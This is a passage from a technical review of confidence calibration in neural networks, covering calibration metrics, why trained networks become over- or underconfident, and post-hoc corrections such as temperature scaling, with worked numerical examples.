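$$\text{smCE}(f) = \max_{w} \; \mathbb{E}\bigl[w(v)\,(y - v)\bigr]$$

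Here $v$ is the model's output, $y$ is the label (0 or 1), and $w$ is any weighting function with values between −1 and 1 and a slope of at most 1. Without the limit on the slope, $w$ could be −1 at 0.499 and +1 at 0.501, so the maximum would equal the ECE. With the limit, nearby outputs must have nearly equal weights, and the error in the example falls to about 0.0005.

The remaining measure multiplies the errors $r_i = y_i - v_i$ of every pair of predictions and gives most weight to pairs with similar outputs:

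$$\text{kCE}(f)^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} r_i\, r_j\, K(v_i, v_j)$$

The kernel function $K$ sets how fast the weight falls as two outputs move apart. A measure that uses the Laplace kernel, $e^{-|v_i - v_j|}$, tracks the distance from calibration, but one that uses the more familiar Gaussian kernel does not.

Later work applied the same idea to the ECE. SmoothECE replaces the bins of a reliability diagram with a smoothed curve and sets the amount of smoothing automatically. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) instead adds a little random noise to the logits before measuring, which removes the jumps and makes it possible to estimate the result from a finite sample.

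### Splitting a proper score

The Brier score avoids bins altogether, but it measures calibration and refinement together. The split between the two, given earlier as a formula, takes one line of algebra. Consider all the cases with score $s$, and let $c$ be the share of them that turn out positive. A positive case has a squared error of $(1-s)^2$ and a negative one $s^2$, so the average for the group is

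$$c(1-s)^2 + (1-c)s^2 = s^2 - 2cs + c = (s-c)^2 + c(1-c)$$

The Brier score, averaged over all groups, is the calibration error plus the refinement error. For the ten predictions, counting a correct answer as positive, it is 0.260, of which 0.052 is calibration error and 0.208 is refinement error. A model that gave every answer a confidence of 0.70, the overall accuracy, would score 0.210. Perfect recalibration would remove this network's calibration error and lower its score to 0.208, only slightly better than that model's.

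Cross-entropy splits the same way. Its calibration term for a group is $c \ln\frac{c}{s} + (1-c)\ln\frac{1-c}{1-s}$, which grows without limit as $s$ approaches 1 if some of the group's answers are wrong. In the example, cross-entropy is 0.854 and calibration accounts for 29% of it, compared with 20% of the Brier score, because cross-entropy penalizes the two wrong answers at 0.95 more heavily.

Recent papers report these scores beside the ECE because useless corrections, such as replacing every confidence with the network's overall accuracy, can improve the ECE. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (Hebbalaguppe, Shastry and colleagues, 2026) describes a less obvious example, in which a tumour classifier gives every "malignant" answer a confidence of 0.7 and every "benign" answer 0.8, the share of each that was correct in validation. Its accuracy is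 unchanged and its calibration is good, but a doctor can no longer tell a doubtful malignant finding from a clear one.

Real training methods can have a similar effect. *Unified Evaluation Of Neural Network Calibration & Refinement* (Singh, Bay and Mirabile, 2021) measures refinement by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. On CIFAR-100, training with softened labels cut the ECE from 19.1% to 5.8% but also lowered AUROC from 85.2% to 81.5%. The ten predictions in the example have an AUROC of 45%, slightly worse than random order.

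In *CalArena*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) compared dozens of post-hoc corrections in nearly 2,000 experiments and ranked them by how much they lowered the Brier score. Remapping confidences cannot reduce refinement error, so any improvement must come from better calibration, and any loss of refinement counts against the method. Corrections that sort confidences into bins ranked well on the 15-bin ECE but poorly on the Brier score. Berta and colleagues kept the ECE only as a diagnostic and preferred the Brier score to cross-entropy because a single wrong answer at a confidence of 1 makes cross-entropy infinite.

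This argument applies to comparisons between corrections of the same network. When two different networks are compared, one may have a lower Brier score because its refinement is better, so comparing their calibration still requires estimating the calibration error.

### Newer estimators

No calibration metric is generally accepted. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* counts 82 major metrics, including a separate family for object detectors, and reports that about ten new ones have been proposed each year since 2017.

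Calibration error is the loss that the best possible remapping of a model's confidence scores would remove. The most promising recent approach estimates it by fitting a remapping on part of the test data and measuring how much that remapping lowers the loss on the rest. An imperfect remapping removes too little loss, so the estimate is too low on average. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended this method from squared error and cross-entropy to the absolute gaps that the ECE uses.

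The ordinary ECE can be seen as a cruder version of the same procedure. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) treats the accuracy of each bin as a correction fitted to the test data, and the ECE as the average size of that correction. Noise can inflate the result because the correction is fitted and measured on the same data.

Nobody knows the true calibration error of a real classifier, so Berta and colleagues built test cases with a known error. They took the outputs of real classifiers, fitted a curve that gives the probability of each class for each output, and drew new labels from those probabilities. On two-class problems, most estimators that fit and measure on the same data gave too high an ECE in 69% to 98% of trials, compared with 13% to 34% for the variants of V-ECE.

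However, the default V-ECE was statistically tied on accuracy with an ordinary ECE that used 15 equal-mass bins. The new method had a clear advantage in measuring full calibration with three or more classes, where it beat all four other methods but typically recovered only about 72% of the true error. All the classifiers used tabular data, so the ranking may differ for images or text.

V-ECE also divides the error into overconfidence and underconfidence, which in the ten-prediction example are 0.17 and 0.04.

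Besides the calibration slope and intercept, medical statisticians often report the average gap between a smoothed calibration curve and the diagonal. This average has the same upward bias, and *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries* (2026) offers ways to correct it.

For the confidence of the top answer, an equal-mass ECE is still a reasonable choice if the paper also reports the number of bins, the size of the test set, the ECE that a calibrated model would get by chance, and a proper score. The reliability diagram can also show some of this information. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) adds a measure of sharpness to the diagram, which is closely related to refinement. Without that measure, two corrections with similar curves were hard to tell apart.

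### Errors among cases with the same score

All of these measures average over cases with equal or similar scores, so they miss errors that cancel among those cases. Suppose a model gives 1,000 patients a 0.7 probability of disease, and 700 of them have it. The model is calibrated at that score, but half of these patients may have a true probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.5. If doctors treat only patients whose score is above 0.8, they will fail to treat the 500 whose true probability is 0.9.

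The cost of this mixing is the grouping loss, the subject of *Beyond calibration* (2022), which gives examples of classifiers that are accurate and calibrated and still have a high grouping loss. For the Brier score, it is the variance of the true probability $q$ among cases with the same score, and it is part of the refinement error:

$$c(1-c) = \underbrace{\text{average of } q(1-q)}_{\text{irreducible}} + \underbrace{\text{variance of } q}_{\text{grouping loss}}$$

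For the 1,000 patients, the refinement error of 0.21 is the sum of an error of 0.17 that no model could remove and a grouping loss of 0.04. Only a model that makes better use of the inputs can separate the two kinds of patient.

Grouping loss is harder to measure than calibration because it depends on each patient's true probability of disease, and only whether the patient has the disease can be observed. A practical method is to split the cases in each bin into two groups by their input features, choosing the split that makes the groups' accuracies differ most. A grouping diagram plots the two accuracies beside the bin's average. The method gives only a lower limit on the loss, because another split might reveal more, and it requires the features as well as the scores.

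Often a tester already knows which groups matter, such as patients at a particular hospital or pedestrians at night. Multicalibration requires a model to be calibrated within every group on a chosen list, and the groups may overlap. Computer scientists introduced it in 2018 as a standard of fairness between groups, as Błasiok and colleagues recount. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) defines a bias for each group and each score. For a model with one fixed output per input, the bias is

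$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i:\, f(x_i) = v} h(x_i)\,(v - y_i)$$

where $h(x_i)$ is 1 if case $i$ belongs to the group and 0 otherwise. A perfectly multicalibrated model has an expected bias of zero for every group and every score $v$. If a model's answers at 0.8 are right 90% of the time at one hospital and 70% at another of equal size, the biases are −0.05 and +0.05. They cancel in the ordinary ECE, but multicalibration counts both.

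The requirement covers only the groups on the list, and each added group makes it harder to check. Dividing a test set of 10,000 images evenly into 20 groups with 15 bins each leaves about 33 images per bin. At a confidence of 0.8, chance alone then produces an average gap of nearly 0.06 between confidence and accuracy, even in a perfectly calibrated model.

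## Why trained networks are overconfident or underconfident

The standard explanation of overconfidence starts from the fact that training lowers cross-entropy only on a finite sample. This explanation fits the image classifiers of 2017 well, and later theory supports much of it. But it does not explain why several newer image models are underconfident, and researchers have tested only some of the possible causes.

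### How confidence outgrows accuracy

Even after a network classifies nearly every training example correctly, larger logits lower its training loss. They raise its confidence without changing its answers. On new data, some of its answers are wrong, so larger logits can raise the loss.

The table shows this calculation for a simplified two-class network that gives every answer the same confidence. The network classifies all of its training images and 80% of new ones correctly.

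| Confidence | Loss on training images | Loss on new images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.93 |

The loss on new images is lowest at a confidence of 0.80, the calibrated value, but the training loss keeps falling as confidence rises well above that. Accuracy is the same in every row, so a developer who tracks only accuracy would not notice the overconfidence.

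Cross-entropy reaches its minimum only when the network gives the true class of every training example a probability of exactly 1. Softmax can produce a 1 only from infinitely large differences between logits, so the weights have to grow without limit, a tendency that *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020) calls weight magnification. *Cut your Losses with Squentropy* (2023) tracked the size of the final layer's weights in three training runs. The weights stayed much smaller under a loss that adds a squared-error term to cross-entropy than under cross-entropy alone. This is evidence that the loss drives the growth of the weights, but it doesn't show that this growth is the only source of overconfidence.

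### The experiments of 2017

Guo and colleagues looked for the cause of miscalibration by changing one feature of a network at a time. They trained ResNets on CIFAR-100, varying the number of layers in one series and the number of filters per layer in another. Larger networks tended to make fewer errors but had a much higher ECE, and even the smallest ones were somewhat miscalibrated. They also added batch normalization, which rescales the signals between layers and speeds up training, to a 6-layer network. This slightly improved accuracy but worsened calibration, at both low and high learning rates.

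The result on weight decay bears most directly on the growth of logits, because weight decay adds a penalty for large weights to the loss. In a 110-layer ResNet, increasing weight decay lowered the ECE, even well past the amount that gave the best accuracy. Developers at the time were using less weight decay, and the best ImageNet networks of 2015 used about a tenth as much as earlier ones.

In one training run on CIFAR-100, Guo and colleagues cut the learning rate to a tenth of its value after 250 passes through the data, and both the test error and the test loss dropped immediately. The test loss then rose, meaning the predicted probabilities got worse, while the test error fell further, from 29% to 27%. This can happen because cross-entropy penalizes confident errors heavily. A wrong answer adds 1.6 to the loss if the network gave the true class a probability of 0.2, and 4.6 if it gave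 it 0.01, so 27 very confident errors can produce a higher total loss than 29 less confident ones.

Guo and colleagues wrote that they could not claim causality. For the networks they trained, their evidence is stronger than a correlation, because they changed each feature deliberately. But a deeper network also fits its training data more closely and trains differently, so the experiments don't establish that growing logits caused the higher ECE. The networks are almost a decade old, and most of these tests used small photographs.

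### Training data and new data

If overconfidence comes from fitting the training data too closely, a network should be calibrated on that data. *The Calibration Generalization Gap* (2022) found that networks are often very well calibrated on their training sets throughout training. Calibration error was higher on test data, but the increase was no larger than the gap between test error and training error. So a network that is calibrated on its training data, and does nearly as well on new data, should also be nearly calibrated on new data. If training continues indefinitely, every confidence approaches 1 and the ECE approaches the test error, so a network that is wrong on 27% of new images would end up with an ECE of 0.27.

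Networks that predict positions instead of classes can also be overconfident. *A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (Deng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examined seven models that reconstruct a scene from photographs and attach a confidence to every pixel. It compared the size of the error implied by the confidence with the actual error. The two differed by a median factor of 2.4, and the actual error was nearly always larger.

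Deng and colleagues then tested whether more training would help. They resumed training one released model, DUSt3R, on a dataset it had already been trained on. The ratio of its actual errors to its predicted errors fell from 2.79 to 1.10 after about 300 updates, then stayed between 0.91 and 1.12 for ten more passes through the data. But when they trained a new confidence output for the same model, it was calibrated on the training frames and overconfident on held-out frames. Incomplete training therefore cannot explain the overconfidence.

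For another model, MASt3R, a change in how the evaluation scaled the scene accounted for 55% to 64% of the overconfidence on one dataset, so overfitting was not the whole explanation either.

### Overconfidence in simple models

Overconfidence can occur even without the excess parameters that let large networks memorize their training data, though many researchers blamed it on this excess. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) proved this for logistic regression in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*. Logistic regression multiplies each of $d$ input features by a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through an S-shaped curve, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. They assumed random Gaussian inputs and labels that follow such a model with true weights $w_*$. Even with far more examples than weights, the fitted model is overconfident at every confidence level between 0.5 and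 1.

The proof compares the fitted weights $\hat{w}$ with the true ones. When the model outputs a probability $p$, the actual probability is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma\left(\frac{\|w_*\|}{\|\hat{w}\|}\cos\theta \cdot \sigma^{-1}(p) + \|w_*\|\sin\theta \cdot Z\right)\right]$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two sets of weights and $Z$ is a standard normal random number. If the fitted weights matched the true ones, the expression would equal $p$. Fitting to a finite sample makes them point in a slightly wrong direction, which shrinks the cosine and adds the random term. The random term lowers the average because the S-curve flattens as it approaches 1, so upward deviations gain less than downward ones lose. Fitted weights that are too large reduce the probability further. Suppose the true weights have length 2, and the fitted ones are 10% longer and 18 degrees off. Then events to which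 the model gives a probability of 0.90 happen only about 85% of the time.

The effect is roughly proportional to $d/n$, where $n$ is the number of examples, so doubling the data about halves it. Bai and colleagues also tried logistic regression on 25,000 CIFAR-10 photographs from five classes. It was overconfident on the real labels, and more so on artificial labels they drew from a logistic model so that the assumptions about labels would hold exactly.

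Their theorem covers only training without weight decay or any other regularization, and they note that a penalty on large weights will generally reduce the error. They also constructed a different S-curve that makes the fitted model underconfident, but only slightly, and in their simulation only for probabilities between 0.50 and 0.51.

In ordinary logistic regression the number of weights equals the number of input features, so Bai and colleagues could not vary one without the other. *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2022) analysed a two-layer network with a fixed random first layer, where the two numbers can vary independently. With almost no regularization, overconfidence was worst when the network had just enough parameters to fit all the training labels, and adding more parameters improved calibration. Guo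 and colleagues found the opposite when they enlarged their ResNets, so having more parameters does not by itself make a model more overconfident.

Clarté and colleagues also compared two ways of choosing the regularization strength. Choosing the strength that gave the fewest errors left the model consistently overconfident, while choosing the one that gave the lowest test loss brought it closer to calibration and made it underconfident for some network sizes. Because its first layer is random, the model omits feature learning, which matters a great deal in real networks.

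### When a lower loss does bring calibration

Some networks are well calibrated after ordinary training, and a theory of miscalibration has to account for them. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) begins with a case in which training produces a miscalibrated model even with unlimited data. Half the examples belong to class 0, with a single feature $x$ spread evenly between −3 and 1. The other half belong to class 1, with $x$ spread evenly between −1 and 3. Where the two ranges overlap, the true probability of class 1 is 0.5, and above $x = 1$ it is 1. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-curve, which gives a probability of about 0.81 on both sides of $x = 1$, far too high just below the boundary and too low just above it. The model could output a constant 0.5, which would be perfectly calibrated, but its loss would be higher.

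Their main theorem gives the condition that this example violates: no smooth remapping of the model's outputs can lower its loss by much. For two classes and squared error, they proved that

$$\text{smCE}(f)^2 \;\le\; \text{loss of } f \;-\; \text{lowest loss after a smooth remapping of } f$$

where smCE is the smooth calibration error. If no such remapping can lower the loss by more than 0.0004, for example, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.02. They also proved a bound in the other direction, so a nearly calibrated model has little to gain from remapping. The model may be far from the best possible one, as long as this particular kind of improvement is unavailable.

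A deep network can carry out a smooth remapping with a few extra layers, which logistic regression cannot. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that a well-trained deep network will therefore already have made any easy improvement of this kind. However, the theorem is about loss on new data. The classifiers of 2017 fitted small datasets almost perfectly, so their training loss was a poor guide to their test loss. Newer models train on so much data that the two losses are nearly the same, which would explain why many of them are better calibrated. This last step is heuristic and not part of the proof.

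### Inputs far from the training data

Another theorem concerns inputs unlike anything in the training set. Most image networks of the 2010s used the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region its logits are linear functions of the input. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows that an input moving outwards from the origin in a straight line eventually enters a region it never leaves. From then on, the differences between logits grow in proportion to the distance, and the confidence approaches 1 in almost every direction.

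For instance, if two logits move apart by 0.5 for every unit of distance, a two-class network reaches a confidence of 0.993 after 10 units. Dividing the logits by 2 only doubles the distance needed to reach that confidence, so no rescaling of the logits can prevent high confidence far from the data. Hein and colleagues proved that radial basis function networks, whose outputs depend on the distance to stored training examples, avoid this problem because they give all classes nearly equal probabilities far from the data.

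The theorem does not directly apply to images, because it requires inputs that can grow without limit and pixel brightness is bounded. Hein and colleagues still used the idea to produce images that networks classify with high confidence. The theorem also does not explain overconfidence on ordinary test images, which resemble the training data.

### Newer image models

The trend that Guo and colleagues had reported no longer held by 2021. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) measured 180 image models from 16 families. Several recent families were more accurate and better calibrated than the networks of 2017. Two of the best families do not use convolutions, the small filters that older networks slide across an image. One of these families, the Vision Transformer, cuts the image into patches and relates every patch to every other.

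Within most families, larger models were still slightly worse calibrated, but they were also more accurate. Minderer and colleagues tested whether accuracy or calibration matters more when a model can refer difficult cases to a person at a fixed cost. They compared a small Vision Transformer (19.4% error, ECE 0.010) with a large one (11.8% error, ECE 0.017). The large model had the lower total cost at every cost per referral and every referral rate they tried.

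Hekler and colleagues tested this again in 2025. They compared three models published in 2022 and 2023 (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older designs (ResNet, the Vision Transformer and the Swin Transformer). Reliability diagrams showed that the newer models were underconfident rather than overconfident. On ImageNet, ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time and had an ECE of 0.094, while the Vision Transformer was right 81.8% of the time and had an ECE of 0.038. If ConvNeXt was underconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 77%.

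Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one fitted number, easily corrected this underconfidence. It lowered ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016 and the Vision Transformer's to 0.021, so ConvNeXt was the better calibrated of the two after the correction. By the theorem of Błasiok and colleagues, a simple remapping could not have improved ConvNeXt this much if the network had fully minimized its loss on new images. One plausible reason training did not find this remapping is that ConvNeXt's training did not simply minimize cross-entropy on ordinary images with ordinary labels.

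Hekler and colleagues then measured the models on 97 variants of ImageNet. Of these, 95 applied 19 kinds of damage, such as blur, fog or compression, at five levels of severity. The other two were ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set, and ImageNet-A, which contains photographs chosen because a ResNet misclassifies them. As the damage grew worse, the older models' ECE rose, as earlier studies had found. The newer models also made more errors, but their ECE fell. On ImageNet-V2, the newer models' ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while the older models' rose by 0.016 to 0.051.

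Unfamiliar data generally raise a model's confidence relative to its accuracy. A model that starts out underconfident can therefore be better calibrated on such data than one whose underconfidence has been corrected on ordinary images. At the two highest levels of image damage, temperature scaling raised EVA's expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.018 and 0.034 compared with no correction.

The ImageNet results also failed to carry over to medicine. Hekler and colleagues adapted four of the models to four biomedical datasets:

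- 780 breast ultrasound images, benign or malignant
- 5,586 chest X-rays of children, with or without pneumonia
- 10,015 photographs of skin lesions of seven types
- 109,309 retinal scans in four diagnostic classes

On all four, the convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers. When Hekler and colleagues damaged the skin images, calibration error rose along with classification error in every model, including ConvNeXt and BEiT, so the unusual behaviour seen on damaged ImageNet photographs had disappeared. They concluded that the behaviour came from how the models were trained rather than from their architecture, and especially from pretraining on huge numbers of similar photographs.

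### Which causes experiments have isolated

Label smoothing, which trains a network towards probabilities slightly below 1 for the true class, has the clearest experimental support as a cause of underconfidence. Minderer and colleagues trained EfficientNet-B4 with different amounts of label smoothing and found that more smoothing gave lower confidence. In their survey, the only model family trained with label smoothing was strongly underconfident, and its ECE fell on damaged images. Hekler and colleagues later saw the same pattern in newer models. Label smoothing can therefore produce the pattern reported in 2025, but nobody has shown that it did so in ConvNeXt, BEiT or EVA.

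The evidence on pretraining is mixed. Minderer and colleagues pretrained a family of large ResNets on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images, then trained them further on ImageNet. More pretraining data made the models more accurate but had no consistent effect on calibration. After temperature scaling, the ECE of the smallest model was 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185, respectively. Pretraining for longer on the same data had a small effect on calibration. In one model, it cut the error rate from 23.2% to 17.6% and raised the ECE from 0.019 to 0.028.

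These results suggest that a larger pretraining set is not enough to improve calibration, although the final stage of training used the same 1.3 million images each time and may have hidden a difference. Pretraining is also unlikely to explain the underconfidence by itself, because the Vision Transformer that Hekler and colleagues tested had been pretrained on essentially the same large image collection as ConvNeXt.

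Data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, is a plausible cause because it makes the training images harder than the test images, but neither study varied it separately.

The evidence that architecture affects calibration comes from comparing models that were already trained. Minderer and colleagues inferred that architecture matters because neither size nor pretraining explained the differences between model families, and the best-calibrated families were not convolutional. On biomedical images, however, Hekler and colleagues found that convolutional networks were better calibrated. They suggest that convolutions suit the fine local patterns in medical scans, which is plausible but untested. The models in both studies also differ in training recipe. Separating its effect from that of architecture would take many large training runs that change one ingredient at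 a time, which Hekler and colleagues left to a later study.

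## Correcting confidence after training

Post-hoc calibration corrects a trained network's outputs without changing the network. An engineer runs the network on a calibration set of labelled data kept out of training, and records each output with the true class. She then fits a function that turns those outputs into probabilities that better match the labels, and applies it to every later output. She should not reuse the training data, because networks are often well calibrated on it and there would be little to correct. Most of these methods assume that later inputs resemble the calibration set, although some newer ones are designed for inputs that do not.

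In 2017, the best function for correcting the confidence of most neural networks seemed to have a single adjustable number, the temperature. In newer comparisons, more flexible functions often do better, provided that something stops them from overfitting.

### Corrections for two classes

Histogram binning sorts the calibration cases into bins by their predicted probability for the positive class, then replaces every probability in a bin with the share of the bin's cases that were positive. If a malware detector gave 200 files a score between 0.8 and 0.9 and 120 of them were malware, any later file with a score in that range gets 0.60. The method assumes nothing about the shape of the error, but it loses the order of the files within a bin, since scores of 0.81 and 0.89 both become 0.60. The result also depends on where the bin boundaries fall. Bayesian binning into quantiles (BBQ) reduces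 that dependence by averaging over many ways of drawing the bins.

Isotonic regression fits its step boundaries to the data by finding the non-decreasing step function with the lowest squared error on the calibration set. The algorithm starts with one step per case, in order of score, and merges neighbouring steps wherever the higher score has the lower share of positives. Suppose five cases have scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 and labels of 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The labels at 0.4 and 0.6 are in the wrong order, so the algorithm pools them, and the outputs are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. Every score from 0.7 upwards now gets an output of 1 on the basis of only two positive cases, and a single later negative case in that range would make cross-entropy infinite. A variant called centred isotonic regression joins the middles of the steps with straight lines, which removes most of the ties.

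Platt scaling assumes that the true probability is an S-shaped function of the network's logit $z$. It fits the curve $\sigma(az + b)$, choosing the stretch $a$ and the shift $b$ to minimize cross-entropy on the calibration set. Fitting two numbers takes little data, but extra data will not help if the true relation has another shape. Some software applies the curve to the probability $p$ instead of the logit. No choice of $a$ and $b$ can then leave every $p$ unchanged, so this version can make an already calibrated model worse.

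Beta calibration and quadratic scaling extend Platt scaling to allow more flexible curves. Beta calibration uses $\sigma(a \log p - b \log(1-p) + c)$, which can adjust probabilities near 0 and near 1 differently. Quadratic scaling adds a term in $z^2$, which the correct curve includes when the logits of the positive and negative cases are normally distributed with different variances. If the variances are equal, Platt's curve is exactly right.

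Spline calibration fits a smooth curve $S$, made of cubic pieces, rather than a fixed formula. It adds a penalty on the curve's curvature, $\lambda \int S''(x)^2 dx$, to the loss. A large $\lambda$ makes the curve nearly straight, and a small one lets it follow the noise in the calibration set. A related method fits a spline to the running total of positive cases, which is smoother than the raw rates, and uses the spline's slope as the probability.

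Any of these methods can handle more than two classes by correcting each class separately, as a yes-or-no question, and then rescaling the results so that they sum to one. This is called one-versus-rest calibration. Its drawback is that the separate corrections can change which class has the highest confidence.

### Temperature scaling by hand

Temperature scaling corrects all the classes at once by dividing every logit by the same positive number $T$ before applying softmax:

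$$\hat{q}_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{e^{z_1/T} + \dots + e^{z_K/T}}$$

For an image with the logits (4, 2, 0), the exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 1, so the probabilities are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Dividing the logits by $T = 2$ gives (2, 1, 0), so the exponentials are 7.4, 2.7 and 1, and the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. As $T$ grows, the three probabilities approach one third each, and as $T$ approaches zero, the largest approaches 1.

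The method works even when only the network's probabilities are available. Mattei and Loureiro show that raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to sum to one has the same effect. For $T = 2$, this means taking the square root of each probability before rescaling.

To choose $T$, the engineer minimizes cross-entropy on the calibration set. Write $\beta$ for $1/T$. The loss on one example with true class $y$ is

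$$\log\left(e^{\beta z_1} + \dots + e^{\beta z_K}\right) - \beta z_y$$

The slope of this loss with respect to $\beta$ is the average logit under the scaled probabilities minus the logit of the true class. The loss's curvature is the variance of the logits under the same probabilities. A variance cannot be negative, so the loss is convex in $\beta$. Any local minimum is therefore a global minimum, and a simple search can find it.

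Suppose the calibration set contains 100 images that all have the logits (4, 2, 0), and 67 belong to the first class, 24 to the second and 9 to the third. The average logit of the true class is 0.67 × 4 + 0.24 × 2 = 3.16. The unscaled probabilities give an average of 3.70, and those for $T = 2$ give 3.15. The model's average matches the true one at $T = 1.98$, which minimizes the loss, reducing it from 0.98 to 0.83.

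In *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks*, Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2023) choose the temperature at which the average confidence equals the accuracy, rather than the one that minimizes cross-entropy. For the 100 images, this gives 1.97 instead of 1.98. The two criteria also gave similar temperatures on eight image classifiers. The resulting ECEs differed most for a DenseNet on CIFAR-10, where minimizing cross-entropy lowered the ECE from 7.9% to 3.0% and matching confidence to accuracy lowered it to 2.5%. The choice of criterion seems to matter little for real networks, although Clarté and colleagues constructed artificial tasks on which theirs was clearly better.

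### What a temperature preserves, and when the fit fails

Dividing all the logits by a positive number keeps them in the same order, so neither the predicted class nor the accuracy changes. Mattei and Loureiro proved that no other linear correction of the logits preserves every predicted class, so any more flexible correction that does must be nonlinear.

Temperature scaling keeps the order of the classes for each input, but with three or more classes it can change the order of inputs by confidence. An image with logits (10, 9, 0) has a confidence of 0.73, and one with logits (2, 0, 0) has 0.79. With $T = 2$ the confidences become 0.62 and 0.58, which reverses their order. A clinic that sends the scans with the lowest confidence to a doctor might therefore send different scans after the correction, so the risk-coverage curve can also change.

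Temperature scaling fails if the network makes no errors on the calibration set. The true class then always has the largest logit, so raising $\beta$ always lowers the loss. The best temperature is zero, which turns every confidence into 1. A network that is right 99% of the time has about a 37% chance of making no errors on 100 calibration cases, and temperature scaling would then make it more overconfident.

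Mattei and Loureiro describe two remedies. One is to require $T$ to be at least 1, so that the correction cannot raise confidence. It then cannot fix an underconfident network, such as the ConvNeXt model that Hekler and colleagues tested. The other is to smooth the labels slightly, as if the calibration set also contained a few errors.

### Corrections with more parameters

Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier and shift, so the logit $z_k$ becomes $a_k z_k + b_k$. Matrix scaling replaces the list of logits $z$ with $Wz + b$, where $W$ is a square matrix of weights. It can learn to raise the probability of "dog" when the logit for "cat" is high. Dirichlet calibration applies the same formula to the logarithms of the probabilities and adds a penalty that keeps the weights between different classes small.

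The number of fitted values rises quickly with the number of classes $K$:

| Method | Fitted values | 10 classes | 100 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vector scaling | 2K | 20 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Matrix scaling | K(K + 1) | 110 | 10,100 | 1,001,000 |

Other methods keep the temperature but make it more flexible. Ensemble temperature scaling takes a weighted average of the scaled probabilities, the original ones and equal probabilities for all classes, and fits the weights along with $T$. Several research groups have used a small extra network to output a separate $T$ for each input. Suppose sharp photographs need a temperature of 1 and blurred ones need 3. A single value in between would make predictions underconfident on the sharp photographs and overconfident on the blurred ones, while the extra network could give each photograph a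 suitable temperature without changing any predicted class. But the network has many more weights to fit, so it needs more labelled data. Relaxed softmax, a method for pedestrian detectors, learns an input-dependent temperature during training.

### The comparison of 2017

Guo and colleagues compared these corrections on 19 networks trained on ten image and text datasets. Temperature scaling gave the lowest ECE for ten of the 19 networks. The table shows two of the image networks, with ECE computed with 15 bins.

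| Correction | ECE, ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100 | Error rate | ECE, DenseNet-161 on ImageNet | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.53% | 27.83% | 6.28% | 22.57% |
| Histogram binning | 2.66% | 34.78% | 4.52% | 48.32% |
| Isotonic regression | 4.99% | 28.41% | 5.18% | 23.20% |
| BBQ | 5.46% | 28.56% | 3.51% | 47.58% |
| Temperature scaling | 1.26% | 27.83% | 1.99% | 22.57% |
| Vector scaling | 1.32% | 27.82% | 2.24% | 22.54% |
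| Matrix scaling | 25.49% | 38.77% | did not converge | – |

Matrix scaling worsened the ResNet's calibration because it fitted 10,100 parameters to only 5,000 calibration images. Vector scaling learned nearly the same multiplier for every class, so it behaved much like temperature scaling. Guo and colleagues concluded that neural network miscalibration was "intrinsically low dimensional" and that simple methods corrected it best.

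The results on text datasets were less clear. On a collection of news articles in 20 categories, histogram binning lowered the ECE from 8.02% to 3.60%, and temperature scaling lowered it to 4.11%. On another set of articles, where the ECE started at just 0.85%, only vector scaling lowered it.

The comparison favoured temperature scaling in two ways. ECE measures only the confidence of the top answer, so it did not measure improvements in the probabilities of the other classes. Matrix scaling also had too little protection against overfitting, so its failure did not show that the extra parameters were useless.

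### When one temperature is not enough

Chidambaram and Ge (2023), in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*, proved that temperature scaling can fail badly when classes overlap. In their simplest example, each input is a single number. Class A is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and class B from $\alpha$ to $\alpha + 1$, and many other pairs of classes overlap in the same way. Where A and B overlap, each has a true probability of 0.5, but a network that has memorized its training labels gives nearly all the probability to one of them, depending on which training examples are nearby.

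A temperature cannot repair this. Suppose there are 100 classes, and the network gives A a high logit and the other 99 equal logits. The best temperature for these inputs gives A a probability of 0.5 and spreads the rest evenly, so B gets about 0.005 instead of 0.5. This calibrates the top answer but leaves the full list of probabilities badly wrong. The same temperature also lowers confidence on inputs where the classes do not overlap and high confidence was correct.

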